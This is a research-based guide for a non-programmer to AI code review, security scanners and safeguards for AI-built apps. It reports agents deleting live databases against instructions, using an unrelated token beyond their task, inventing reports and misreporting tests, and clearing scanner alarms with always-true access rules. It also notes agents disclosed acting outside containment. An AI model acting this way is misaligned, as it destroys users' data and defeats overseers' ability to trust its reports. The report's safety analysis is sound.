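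Song, who worked alone, discloses reusing Claude reviews from earlier studies that hadn't been peer reviewed. In one set, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that Claude had written them. Song excluded that set and 14 failed sessions, but the remaining Claude records also lack the model's raw output.

Language may also have affected the result. The program matched findings to planted errors by looking for words from Korean descriptions of the errors. In the first round, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in new conversations were in English, while the other reviewers mostly wrote in Korean. The program may therefore have undercounted the errors Claude found, which would make a second review by GPT-5.4 look more useful than it was.

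Only a third of the work was code. On that third, Claude in a new conversation had the highest combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, but Song didn't test whether that lead was more than chance. When Song repeated the two-review comparison on another group's published data, mixing models gave no detectable benefit. A different model is worth trying, but these results don't justify counting on the gain from the main comparison, where it found a third more errors.

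### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this question on a much larger scale, though with multiple-choice questions instead of code. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, looking only at questions that both had answered wrongly.

A reviewer that misreads the voucher request in the same way the agent did will confirm the $99 price. If it makes a different mistake, it will at least disagree with the code, which gives the teacher a reason to look.

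| Question collection | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts 60 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. A user who replaces one leading model with another therefore shouldn't assume their mistakes are unrelated.

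Better models still make fewer mistakes, so two strong models may share fewer wrong answers in total even though they agree more often when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may choose the same ones, though the effect on review is the same whatever the cause.

They also used models as judges and found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself. This happened because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. The overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company or family. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves.

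Models from different companies can be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Users of coding platforms can also choose a reviewer from the same company by accident. Lemkin's Replit agent ran on Claude models, so if he had pasted its code into Claude for a second opinion, Anthropic's models would have both written and reviewed it.

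A vote among many models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the majority often outvoted it. This is another reason to look into an objection that only one reviewer raises.

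### Wrong code that passes and correct code that fails

A reviewer that objected to everything would find every error, so how a reviewer treats correct code also matters. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten current models review code that the same ten models had written. Each model reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, which were paired so that each pair contained a wrong and a correct solution to the same request, both written by the same model.

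Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong solutions. The other three, all OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. The reviewers each judged both solutions correctly in only 4 to 19 percent of the pairs.

Every reviewer accepted correct solutions at most 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which limits the likelihood ratio of an approval. A lenient reviewer that accepts 77 percent of wrong code can accept at most 92 percent of correct code, a ratio of about 1.2. For the strict reviewers, the ratio is at most about 1.6. If the teacher thought a feature had a 50 percent chance of being right, a lenient reviewer's approval would raise her estimate to at most 54 percent, and a strict reviewer's to at most 61 percent.

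The reviewers might do better with more information than this experiment gave them. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's reviewer did significantly better when it could see the whole project instead of only the change.

Approvals were much more informative in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which tested five older models on correct and buggy versions of short programs from three public collections. When GPT-4o had to answer just yes or no, it accepted 64 percent of the correct programs in the largest collection and 3.7 percent of the buggy ones. It was therefore about 17 times as likely to accept a correct program as a buggy one.

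The source of the bugs may explain much of this difference. Jin and Chen used collections of known bugs, such as a wrong operator or a missing step in an otherwise correct program. The wrong solutions in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* were mistakes that AI agents had made themselves, and a reviewing model may miss them because it is prone to the same mistakes. If so, experiments with planted errors, including Song's, make AI review look better than it will be on a real app.

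Jin and Chen also found that a more demanding prompt can make a reviewer reject more correct code. When GPT-4o had to explain any objection and supply a fix, it rejected 88 percent of the correct programs in the same collection, up from 36 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose from 58 to 62 percent. Across all five models, almost half of the explanations for rejecting correct code were based on a supposed flaw in the program's logic, and 14 percent relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

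A non-programmer might naturally ask the agent to find the problems in the code and fix them. If current models react as GPT-4o did, the agent may then rewrite code that works. Asking for a list of the problems first at least gives her a chance to question it before the agent changes anything.

Security flaws may be easier for a model to recognise than wrong behaviour. Opus found about three quarters or more of the vulnerabilities in the tests of agentic review, and in *Broken by Default* (2026) models reviewing their own provably vulnerable code flagged 79 percent of it. A password left in the code is a flaw in almost any app, but a reviewer can't tell whether $99 is the wrong price unless it knows what the teacher wanted. These detection rates don't show how often the same reviewers would flag safe code.

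### The case for leaving review to AI

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should stop reviewing most code. He cites evidence that human reviewers mostly comment on style and rarely catch deep errors, although reviewing takes 10 to 15 percent of developers' time at large companies. He expects that when an agent writes hundreds of lines, a human reviewer will approve them because they look right and the tests pass. Agents also write code faster than people can read it. He would have an independent agent review every change, and a person step in only when the risk is high or the agents are unsure.

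Monperrus is most convincing when he criticizes human review. A programmer who skims the code and clicks "Approve" also gives false assurance. None of the experiments above compared AI reviewers with people on the same code, so they can't show that people would have done better. But he offers no new data, and his proposal requires agents to be good enough to be the main check on routine changes. The ten models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* weren't good enough, at least with the information they had.

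He also describes agent reviews as "deterministic", meaning that the same code always gets the same review. Song's results contradict this. In three rounds of reviews of the same 30 pieces, Claude found 56, 37 and 29 planted errors. A clean review may therefore partly reflect luck.

Monperrus concedes that a model may approve a defect without any sign of doubt. His main remedy is to require several independent agents to review the code and agree before it goes ahead. Kim and colleagues' results cast doubt on how independent such agents can be. Requiring agreement can also block a lot of good code. If two reviewers each reject 41 percent of correct solutions and their false alarms are unrelated, together they block 65 percent. If they always reject the same solutions, they block only 41 percent, but reviewers that similar probably also miss many of the same flaws.

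He also accepts that a model may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, and proposes specialised security reviewers. The evidence for such reviewers is mixed. Anthropic's harness found more flaws than Opus did alone. But Codex Security, OpenAI's review tool, found nine flaws that GPT-5.6 missed when reviewing directly, while GPT-5.6 alone found 31 that the tool missed and cost about a fifth as much.

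The teacher can't provide the human judgment that Monperrus reserves for risky changes, so following his approach would mean paying a programmer when a change affects personal data or payments.

### A review as a beginner would ask for it

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) imitated an office worker who can't program. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write three Python scripts each: one to collect prices from a website, one to send emails to a list of people and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code then reviewed all nine scripts for security flaws. Kahn and Hastings chose it because someone who gets code from an AI model will probably also ask one to review it.

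Claude Code reported 45 flaws and then merged them into 17 types. Nine types appeared in code from all three models, and 14 appeared in code from at least two. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk comes from the type of task, not from a particular model.

The total of 45 flaws is a poor measure of the scripts' security, because the prompt told Claude Code to list no more than five per script. With nine scripts, it must have reached the limit every time. Kahn and Hastings didn't include any scripts known to be safe, so they can't say whether it would have listed five flaws in those too. They also didn't confirm the findings by hand. The list included both a flaw that could expose a company's internal network, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and unused code rated 4.8. A beginner who received this list wouldn't know which findings were real or how many flaws had been left out.

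If the findings are mostly right, asking another company's model to write the script wouldn't have avoided most of these flaws, but asking one to review it did reveal them. The user then has to find out which are real. For some findings, she can ask the reviewer for steps to try herself, such as which page to open and what she would see there if the flaw is real. If she doesn't see it, she should ask for better evidence before letting the agent change anything. This won't work for flaws that she can't see without technical tools, such as a component with a known weakness.

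## What do external scanners catch and miss?

An external scanner can easily find a component with a known weakness by looking up the component's name and version in a public list of flaws. It doesn't need the agent's account of the code or any information about what the app is for. Scanners are much worse at finding flaws that depend on what the owner wanted.

### How scanners work

The simplest technique is a pattern rule. It describes a known mistake, and the scanner reports every place in the code or database settings that matches it. One rule might look for a function that programmers consider dangerous, and another for a setting that turns off a security check.

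In tracing, the scanner marks every value that a visitor can supply, such as the text in the booking page's search box, and follows it through the code. If the value reaches a sensitive operation without passing a check, the scanner reports it. The classic example of a flaw found this way is SQL injection. Most databases take commands in SQL, so if an app pastes the search text straight into a command, a visitor can type SQL into the box and the database will run it.

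A third technique is to search for passwords and keys left in the code. Many services issue keys in a recognisable format, so they are easy to find unless someone has disguised them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an app whose instructions told the agent to protect an OpenAI key by shifting each letter one or two places in the alphabet. This changed the usual opening, "sk-proj", to "ul-qtpl". A search for "sk-proj" would miss this key, but anyone who read the code could shift the letters back.

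Package checks look for published flaws in the ready-made components that an app uses, so they miss unpublished ones. A platform may also show some published flaws less clearly than others. Lovable reports a package flaw as a security finding only if it is rated critical, and leaves high and medium ones in a separate list. A user could therefore see "No issues found" while that list still contains serious flaws.

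The last technique is to probe the running app with the kinds of requests an attacker would send. Lovable lets users connect a service called Aikido, whose AI agents try to break in and report only the attacks that worked. A probe can reveal a flaw whatever the code looks like, but only if it includes a request that exposes the flaw. Because AI models choose Aikido's attacks, Aikido's results also depend on the models' skill.

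### One rule and one flaw

In many AI-built apps, the page in the visitor's browser queries the database directly. Row-level security, a database feature that decides who may read or change each record, is meant to stop visitors from requesting everyone's data. Suppose the agent creates the yoga teacher's bookings table and forgets to turn this feature on. React Doctor's *Supabase table created without Row Level Security* documents a scanner rule that searches the code for this mistake and reports it. The rule works equally well whatever the app is for.

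Suppose the agent switches the feature on and adds an access rule with the condition "using ( true )". That condition always holds, so everyone can still read every booking, but the table no longer matches the scanner's description of the mistake. Supabase's *Row Level Security* uses the same condition in an example that deliberately makes user profiles public. The condition is wrong for bookings, but the code alone doesn't show what the owner wanted. A scanner that flagged every such condition would raise a false alarm about every table that is meant to be public.

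### What Lovable's scanner tested, then and now

The dispute over CVE-2025-48757, the Lovable flaw that INCIBE lists with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, was partly about access rules that exist but don't protect anything. Palmer works for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but his *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) explains how he found the flaw and gives dates.

On 20 March 2025, Palmer altered a request on Linkable, a site built with Lovable, and got back its whole table of users. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in a Lovable showcase, recorded their database requests and changed each one to fetch all the data. They found inadequate access rules in 170 projects (10.3 percent). The script, a simple probing scanner, never logged in or went beyond the home pages, so it could have missed other exposed data.

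Lovable released a security scan on 24 April. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had an access rule, not whether the rule was right. Lovable's *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025), published that June, says the scan used Supabase's Security Advisor and admits that incorrect database set-ups sometimes slipped through. The Advisor applies fixed rules, which Supabase publishes. They cover more than missing protection, and one checks for a view, a kind of saved query, that exposes the table of users' logins. Palmer's description may be too narrow, but he and Lovable agree that a table with a bad access rule could pass.

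Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May. The database now restricted requests from logged-in users, but the restrictions disappeared when he deleted the part of the request that identified the user. He could read the data and add a record that marked him as having paid. A scan that only checked whether access rules existed would have passed this site. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a teaching app built with Lovable whose login check was reversed, so it gave strangers full access and blocked the real users. The app exposed 18,697 user records.

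Lovable's automatic Quick scan now also looks for access rules that let everyone in, so it should catch "using ( true )". It might still miss a condition such as "this booking has a student", which is true of every booking but doesn't obviously let everyone in. The Deep scan, which usually takes 3 to 13 minutes, also looks for ways users could see or change data that isn't theirs. Lovable warns that neither scan can guarantee security.

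### Which flaws real AI-built apps contain

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source apps that an AI agent, either Claude Code or Lovable, had started and in which AI had written at least 90 percent of the code. Of these, 984 were web apps that anyone could visit, and the researchers picked 200 at random. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every app twice, using two sets of security instructions, one of which included conventional scanners. Merging duplicate reports left 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent tried to confirm each one with a harmless attack, and two researchers then checked the rest by hand. They confirmed 1,186.

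Deng and colleagues found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91 percent), with a median of six flaws among those apps. They rated 66 percent of the flaws critical or high severity. The table shows the six most common types. They didn't test fixed rules separately, so the last column is an inference from how such rules work.

| Type of flaw | Share of flaws | Apps affected | What fixed rules can do |
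|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 28.6% | 64.0% | Find some missing checks, but few wrong ones |
| Injection | 16.8% | 54.0% | Find many by tracing visitors' input |
| Authentication failures | 14.8% | 51.5% | Find passwords in the code, but seldom faulty login logic |
| Cryptographic failures | 9.4% | 36.5% | Find outdated methods and exposed keys |
| Security misconfiguration | 9.1% | 36.5% | Find settings that are unsafe in any app |
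| Supply chain failures | 6.2% | 28.0% | Find vulnerable packages and published secrets |

Fixed rules probably work best on injection, misconfiguration and supply chain failures, which together make up about a third of the flaws. Access control and authentication flaws make up 43 percent, and for these a scanner often can't determine what the app should allow. In one app, the agent required a key for a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open. A general rule couldn't determine whether the older ones were meant to be public.

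More than half of the flaws (55.5 percent) arose because the agent broke a security requirement that the user's request hadn't mentioned. Another 50 flaws came from work the agent had put off and never finished. One app's login code contained a note to add the password check later and "just log them in" until then. Nine in ten of these 50 flaws were critical or high in severity, but a scanner could find many of them by searching for the word "TODO", which programmers use to mark unfinished work.

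The study can count only flaws that the AI auditors found. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the apps and found no new flaws, but the sample was small enough that up to about 15 percent of apps could still contain missed flaws. The auditors also found 95.7 percent of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice app. All 200 apps were open source, so results may differ for private apps.

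Deng and colleagues also tested whether better instructions prevent flaws. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the app to its state before the agent introduced the flaw and asked for the same feature again, three times under each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert | 25.7% |
| The same, plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
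| The same, plus a request for code ready for production | 11.0% |
| The same, with added security guidance for the agent | 11.9% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code takes little effort and more than halved the rate at which flaws came back, but it relies on the model to comply. Self-review barely helped. Detailed instructions may have done harm because the agent followed them too literally. In about a fifth of the runs where a flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk and left the flaw in anyway.

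### Ninety flaws that scanners almost entirely missed

*Broken by Default* shows how badly an independent scanner can do without a suitable rule. Its two authors, who founded the company Cobalt AI, gave 500 programming tasks to seven models and ran their own scanner, COBALT, on the resulting 3,500 programs. It flagged 55.8 percent of them. For 1,055 findings, it also had a proof from Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a mathematical formula.

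Many of the proofs concern integer overflow. Suppose a program reserves memory for *n* numbers of four bytes each, and the computer stores the total size in 32 bits. The size then wraps round to zero at 2³², like a car's mileage counter after its highest number. With *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, the correct size is 2³² + 4 bytes, but the program reserves only 4. When it stores the numbers, it overwrites memory that belongs to something else.

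In a comparison with six other scanners on an earlier set of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 162 programs, 90 of them with a proof.

| Scanner | Programs it examined | Programs it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep and Bandit together | All 250 | 19 (7.6%) |
| Cppcheck | 87 in the language C | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | The same 87 | 0 |
| FlawFinder | The same 87 | 4 |
| CodeQL | The 90 with a proven flaw | 0 |

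The paper attributes the 7.6 percent to all six scanners combined, but that figure comes from Semgrep and Bandit alone. FlawFinder could add four programs at most, and CodeQL didn't examine the other 160. The six scanners missed 88 of the 90 programs with proven flaws. They flagged the other two only for a risky text function in the same code, and none detected the overflow.

The models that had written the programs did far better. They recognised 70 as vulnerable when given 89 of the 90 programs back for a security review.

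These scanners don't depend on the AI's honesty, because nothing a model says about its code can change their findings, but they can still miss flaws. A scanner without a rule for a flaw gives the same clean result whether or not the flaw is there. If a scanner always passes sound code and misses 88 of 90 flawed programs, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1.02 (90 divided by 88), so it is almost no evidence that the code is sound.

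She can't know how much to trust a clean review from the models, because they reviewed only flawed programs. Mistral Large, for example, flagged all 17 of its programs, but it might have flagged sound ones too. The models passed 21 percent of the flawed programs. If they would pass 60 percent of sound ones, a sound program is about 2.8 times as likely as a flawed one to get a clean review. If they would pass only 21 percent of sound ones, a clean review is no evidence that a program is sound.

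The comparison also favours COBALT because it uses the 90 flaws that COBALT itself found, so COBALT couldn't miss any of them. It flagged another 72 programs without proof. The proofs apply to a simplified version of the code. For example, the multiplication above normally wouldn't wrap round on a 64-bit computer. However, when the paper's tests attacked seven selected programs, six of the attacks worked.

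The choice of flaws matters more for the yoga teacher. Of the 90 programs, 68 were in C, whereas the apps that Deng and colleagues collected were mostly in web languages such as JavaScript, where programmers don't reserve memory by hand. A scanner that misses these overflows may still find an SQL injection in her booking page. The 250 programs also came from models that weren't the strongest available, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may be why explicit security instructions lowered the share of flagged programs only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent.

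### When an agent filters the findings

Finding a wrong access rule takes judgment about what the app should allow, which is a reason to add a model. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, write that tools with fixed rules miss flaws that a reviewer can't spot without understanding who is authorised to do what. They tested three models on past flaws in code from Airbnb, their employer. GPT-5.5 did best when the models reviewed the change that had introduced a flaw, finding 57 percent of 40 flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when the models searched the whole project, finding 69 percent of 49. The samples were small, and another model judged whether each answer matched the known flaw, but even the best reviewers seem to miss a substantial share of real flaws.

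A model can also sort a scanner's findings, as in OpenAI's August 2026 example. Scanners flagged ten possible flaws in two practice apps, and agents confirmed six, dismissed two and left two open for more evidence.

One of the dismissals shows why filtering is useful. A scanner had flagged an SQL command that included an ID from the visitor's request. The code accepted only IDs made up entirely of digits, so a visitor couldn't insert SQL into the command. The scanner's rule matched the dangerous command but didn't account for the check.

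One of the open cases was a possible SQL injection in an app called crAPI, where the code pasted a coupon code into an SQL command. The code checked the coupon first, but the details of that check were in a file the agents didn't have, so they couldn't confirm the flaw. Only confirmed findings went into the instructions for Codex, the coding agent that would make the repairs, so the possible injection was left out. The instructions for crAPI did include a missing time limit and three disabled certificate checks, all rated less urgent than the injection. crAPI is vulnerable on purpose, so the flaw may well be real.

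A programmer would see the open case in the results table and could look for the missing file. A non-programmer who passed the generated instructions to Codex might think the work was finished. The safeguard is mixed because whether anyone repairs the flaw now depends partly on the agents' verdict. Sorting removes false alarms, but it may also discard real flaws, and it can't recover any that the scanner missed.

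### What can a non-programmer do with an alarm?

Without sorting, the user has to deal with the false alarms. Deng and colleagues confirmed only 56 percent of their 2,125 possible flaws. The others were mistaken or impossible to exploit, as far as the researchers could tell. Most of the reports came from AI auditors, so the figure doesn't apply to scanners with fixed rules, but it shows how much checking a list of findings can need.

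On Lovable, a user can respond to a scanner's finding by clicking "Try to fix", which sends it to the AI that builds the app, or by ignoring it and giving a reason. Lovable advises users who aren't sure whether a finding applies to ask that same AI. The model that may have caused the flaw then helps decide whether it matters, so it's better to ask a different model in a new conversation.

Repairing a harmless finding uses up some of her free fixes and may break working code, but ignoring a real one could do more harm by exposing her students' details. She should therefore treat a critical finding about access to personal data as real unless she has good evidence that it isn't. She can be more relaxed about a minor warning.

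She can run the scan again after the repair, but a clean result shows only that the code no longer matches the rule. According to React Doctor's page, a match doesn't prove that the flaw affects the running app, and the absence of a match doesn't prove that the app is safe. An agent asked to clear the alarm about the bookings table could switch on row-level security and add a policy containing "using ( true )", which would clear the alarm but leave the bookings public.

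Logging in as two students might not reveal this, because the app's pages could still hide other people's bookings. To rule it out, she needs a probe that sends altered requests straight to the database, as Palmer's script did, or someone who knows how to send them.

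## What do isolation, platform defaults and backups guarantee?

Any check can miss a flaw, so the yoga teacher also needs safeguards that limit the harm a missed flaw can do. She can isolate the agent from data and systems it doesn't need, cap what it spends, use a database that denies strangers access by default, and keep backups. These safeguards can work even if every sentence the agent writes is false, but she can't use them to find out whether her app charges $99 or $100 for a class pass with a voucher.

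A written rule can't guarantee that. Suppose she tells the agent never to delete bookings, and it breaks the rule in one session in a thousand (an invented figure). If the risk is the same in every session, the chance that it deletes bookings at least once in 500 sessions is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If the agent has no way to delete bookings, the chance is zero however many sessions she runs.

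### An agent without the live password

On Replit, a setting called DATABASE_URL contains the address and password a program needs to open its database. In the workspace, where the agent builds the app, this setting points to the development database, while in the published app it points to the production database. The agent can't modify production, so if it deleted every table in the development database and then reported that all the bookings were gone, the live bookings would still be there.

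The agent can usually still read live data, so the separation protects the records from changes but doesn't keep them secret from the model.

The Stack quotes Masad as saying that separate databases would "categorically" prevent a loss like Lemkin's, which is fair for commands the agent runs itself. But the agent also writes the app, and the published app has the production password. If a "cancel my booking" button deletes everyone's bookings for that day, the live app will delete them. Separate databases only give the teacher a chance to notice the bug in the development copy first.

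Changes to the database's structure, such as a new column for phone numbers, reach production when the user publishes the app. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* explains that Replit chose a deterministic program to apply these changes. No model decides what to carry over, but the program also applies bad changes. If the agent has renamed a column, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename. If she doesn't, she loses the column's data. She can reduce the risk by first trying the new version on a publish preview, a temporary copy of production.

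This applies only to the database that Replit manages. If she has connected her own database, such as one from Supabase, its password may be in the project's list of secrets, which the agent can check. Until June 2026, a copy of an older app could also share a database with the original, as could their published versions.

### Which of Lemkin's problems did Replit fix?

Tessl reports that Replit launched separate databases on the Monday after Masad promised them. According to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, they began as a trial for new apps, and Replit planned to extend them to everyone. In the Replit forum thread *Development Database?*, a user wrote during the changeover that a database full of real users' data was now labelled "Development Database", and that they couldn't find a production database. Another user replied that only the display had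 changed so far. Anyone who took the label as proof that the databases were separate would have been wrong, even if the agent had said nothing false.

Replit announced in *August 1, 2025* (2025), a list of new features, that its agent could now consult Replit's documentation. It later added a plan mode, in which the user and the agent can discuss changes without making them. Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* summarises a post in which Replit presented these measures, along with rollback, as a response to problems like Lemkin's. Replit had already released a form of rollback, "time travel" through a project's history, in May 2025.

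| Lemkin's problem | Replit's change | Would it have stopped the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Separate databases | Yes, if his app had used them |
| The agent denied that rollback would work | Access to Replit's documentation | Perhaps, if missing information was the cause |
| The agent changed the app during a code freeze | Plan mode | Only while he stayed in that mode |
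| The agent invented people and reports | None of these | No |
| The agent misreported a unit test | None of these | No |

Only the separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data regardless of what the agent told him. Access to the documentation makes the agent more likely to answer correctly, but he would still have been relying on its answer.

Plan mode is harder to classify. Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, reports that turning it on disables the agent's ability to change code, so the agent can only read the project, search documentation and answer questions. Lemkin could have used it to ask questions during the freeze. But SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze, and a user has to turn plan mode off before the agent can make even one small repair.

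In 2026, Replit still offers a Plan switch in its project editor. It also tells users that they can ask for a plan in ordinary language, and that they should say so explicitly if they don't want the agent to start building. A user who relies on such a request has no more protection than Lemkin had when he typed his code freeze in capital letters.

### A key for web domains that could delete a database

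An agent without the password to the live system may still gain access another way. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, the company in lifeof_jer's account. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which sells reservation and payment software to car rental firms. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes how an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login details. The agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, the equivalent of a disk, despite a written instruction not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them.

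To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which is a key that programs use instead of logging in. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and Railway deleted the volume, which contained the live database.

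Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. Railway offers tokens that cover everything in a user's account, one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The token that the agent found covered the whole account. A token for the staging environment alone could not have deleted production, whatever the agent believed it was deleting. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which level of access to choose.

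Railway also had a protection, which the agent bypassed by sending its request from a program instead of the dashboard. When a person deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a program's request took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs.

Narrow permissions guarantee that an agent's forbidden requests will fail, but only if the agent can't get a more powerful key. The teacher would have trouble searching her project for keys and working out what each one can do, so it's easier never to put a powerful one there. Abdelwahab recommends connecting an agent through Railway's own service for AI tools, where the user logs in through the browser, chooses which projects to share and leaves no token on the computer. An agent can still do damage with a tool it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he says that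 because the service offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

### Limits on connections and spending

A network limit restricts which outside addresses the agent or the app can contact. If the teacher's app can reach only her email service and her payment company, an attempt to send the student list anywhere else will fail, even if the agent has described the connection as harmless. But the limit doesn't check what the app sends to those two services, so a faulty reminder email could still send the whole list to a student.

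Spending is simpler to limit. Sawers reports that when a user's monthly credits run out, Replit charges further use to the user's payment method. According to CPO Magazine, Lemkin ran up $607 in extra charges in about a week, $200 of it in one day. A $100 cap that stopped the agent would have limited these charges to $100, no matter how often the agent reported that it was almost finished.

A spending cap that only sends a warning does not limit the bill. A cap on the building platform also won't cover the published app's costs elsewhere, such as for emails. For the live app, the teacher might still prefer a warning, because a hard limit could take her booking page offline during a busy week.

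### Databases that start closed

Under Supabase's new default, nobody can reach a new table over the internet until someone grants access, even if the agent has said the table is public. The default also makes it easier to notice when the agent forgets about access, because the booking page then shows an error that the teacher can see without reading any code. If the table had started open, the page would have worked, but a stranger could also have requested everyone's data.

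When she asks the agent to get rid of the error, it can do so the same way it can clear a scanner's alarm, by letting everyone read everything. The page will look the same as it would with a correct rule.

On Replit, a bad rule would also move from the development copy to the live app, because publishing copies row-level security policies. The user has to approve the update first, but the warnings Replit describes are about changes that could remove data, not rules that expose it. Publishing doesn't copy grants, the permissions that let a database account use a table. If production lacks a grant that the development copy has, the live page may fail even though the preview worked, which is annoying but safer than a leak.

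### Backups out of the agent's reach

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that PocketOS lost its backups because they were on the same volume as the live data. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data in a separate location, in case a data centre fails. It used these to restore PocketOS's data, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered everything. The interruption still lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

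That kind of rescue isn't guaranteed. In denseflux's *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a later thread on Railway's forum, a customer without backups asked for help after an agent wiped a live database. Railway refused in an automated reply, saying it couldn't restore data after a user's actions, including those "taken by the Agent on your behalf". It added that the customer's plan included access to backups. The customer responded with a quotation from Railway that seemed to contradict this.

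Replit now keeps a continuous history of each production database and can restore it to any second of the past seven days. The history is on by default, but users can shorten it to six hours or switch it off. Users on paid plans can also add a daily backup. Rollback, the feature that rescued Lemkin, no longer restores production data. It returns only the code, the development database and the agent's memory to an earlier point.

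If a faulty feature deletes bookings on Monday and the teacher notices on Thursday, she can restore the database to Monday, but she loses every booking students have made since. Replit warns that after restoring to an earlier moment she can't return to the later version, so she should export the current data first. If she notices after ten days, the seven-day history no longer includes Monday.

Replit specifies who may restore a database, but its recovery guide doesn't specify whether the agent can change how long the history lasts. The teacher can avoid the question by keeping a copy where the agent can't access it. Supabase's *Database Backups* advises free-plan customers to export their data regularly and keep copies off-site. If the agent writes the export program and reports that it worked, she is still relying on its report, which she can check by opening the file and looking for a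 booking she made that morning.

### When the AI recommends a weaker setting

An agent that can't remove a barrier may still advise the user to remove it. The marketing team at Thoughtworks ran into this problem twice while preparing its AI-built video tool for 10,000 employees.

The first recommendation was the public storage for unreleased brand material, which could also have exposed data about the company's audiences.

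The second problem was that the AI's solution gave a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person, a role called Access Token Creator. The role would have let the account issue temporary keys and reach databases and other resources far beyond what the task needed. The team noticed before running the code. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the account could have moved through the company's entire cloud workspace.

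A non-programmer would be more likely to spot the problem in the first recommendation, because most people understand what "public" means. They couldn't tell from the name Access Token Creator that the role could open other databases. Thoughtworks says a person caught the problem both times by asking a question, and advises people to ask why whenever an AI suggests a broad permission. But when the team asked about the storage, the answer was that every company does it. The teacher would do better to check the cloud company's own documentation for what else the role opens.

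Thoughtworks can describe only the bad suggestions its team noticed, so its account doesn't show how often people accept them. The automatic checks it recommends could still reject an overly broad permission after the AI has persuaded the user to accept it.

### Harm through permitted routes

Isolation blocks only the actions it forbids, and an app needs no special permission to charge a student $99 instead of $100. It creates the invoice in a table it is allowed to write to, sends it through the approved email service and stays under the spending cap. The backup then saves the wrong amount.

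These safeguards have the same weakness in protecting privacy. The booking page needs to read the bookings table to show students their own classes. If the agent forgets to limit each student to her own records, the page will show other people's bookings using the access it was supposed to have. A closed default doesn't prevent this, because someone had to open the table to the app for the page to work. Restoring a backup can't take details back from someone who has already read them.

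### Doing without honesty isn't the same as withstanding skill

A safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's honesty can still fail if the model is capable enough. PocketOS's staging environment was meant to be separate from production, and that separation didn't depend on anything the agent told Crane. The agent reached production because it found a key that worked in both environments and knew how to write a request with it. A less capable agent might have stopped at the login error. Switching to a stronger model can therefore make the same set-up less safe, even if the new model is just as honest.

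Isolation works only if it is set up correctly and is strong enough that the model can't get round it. The second condition can fail in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had acted outside environments meant to contain them.

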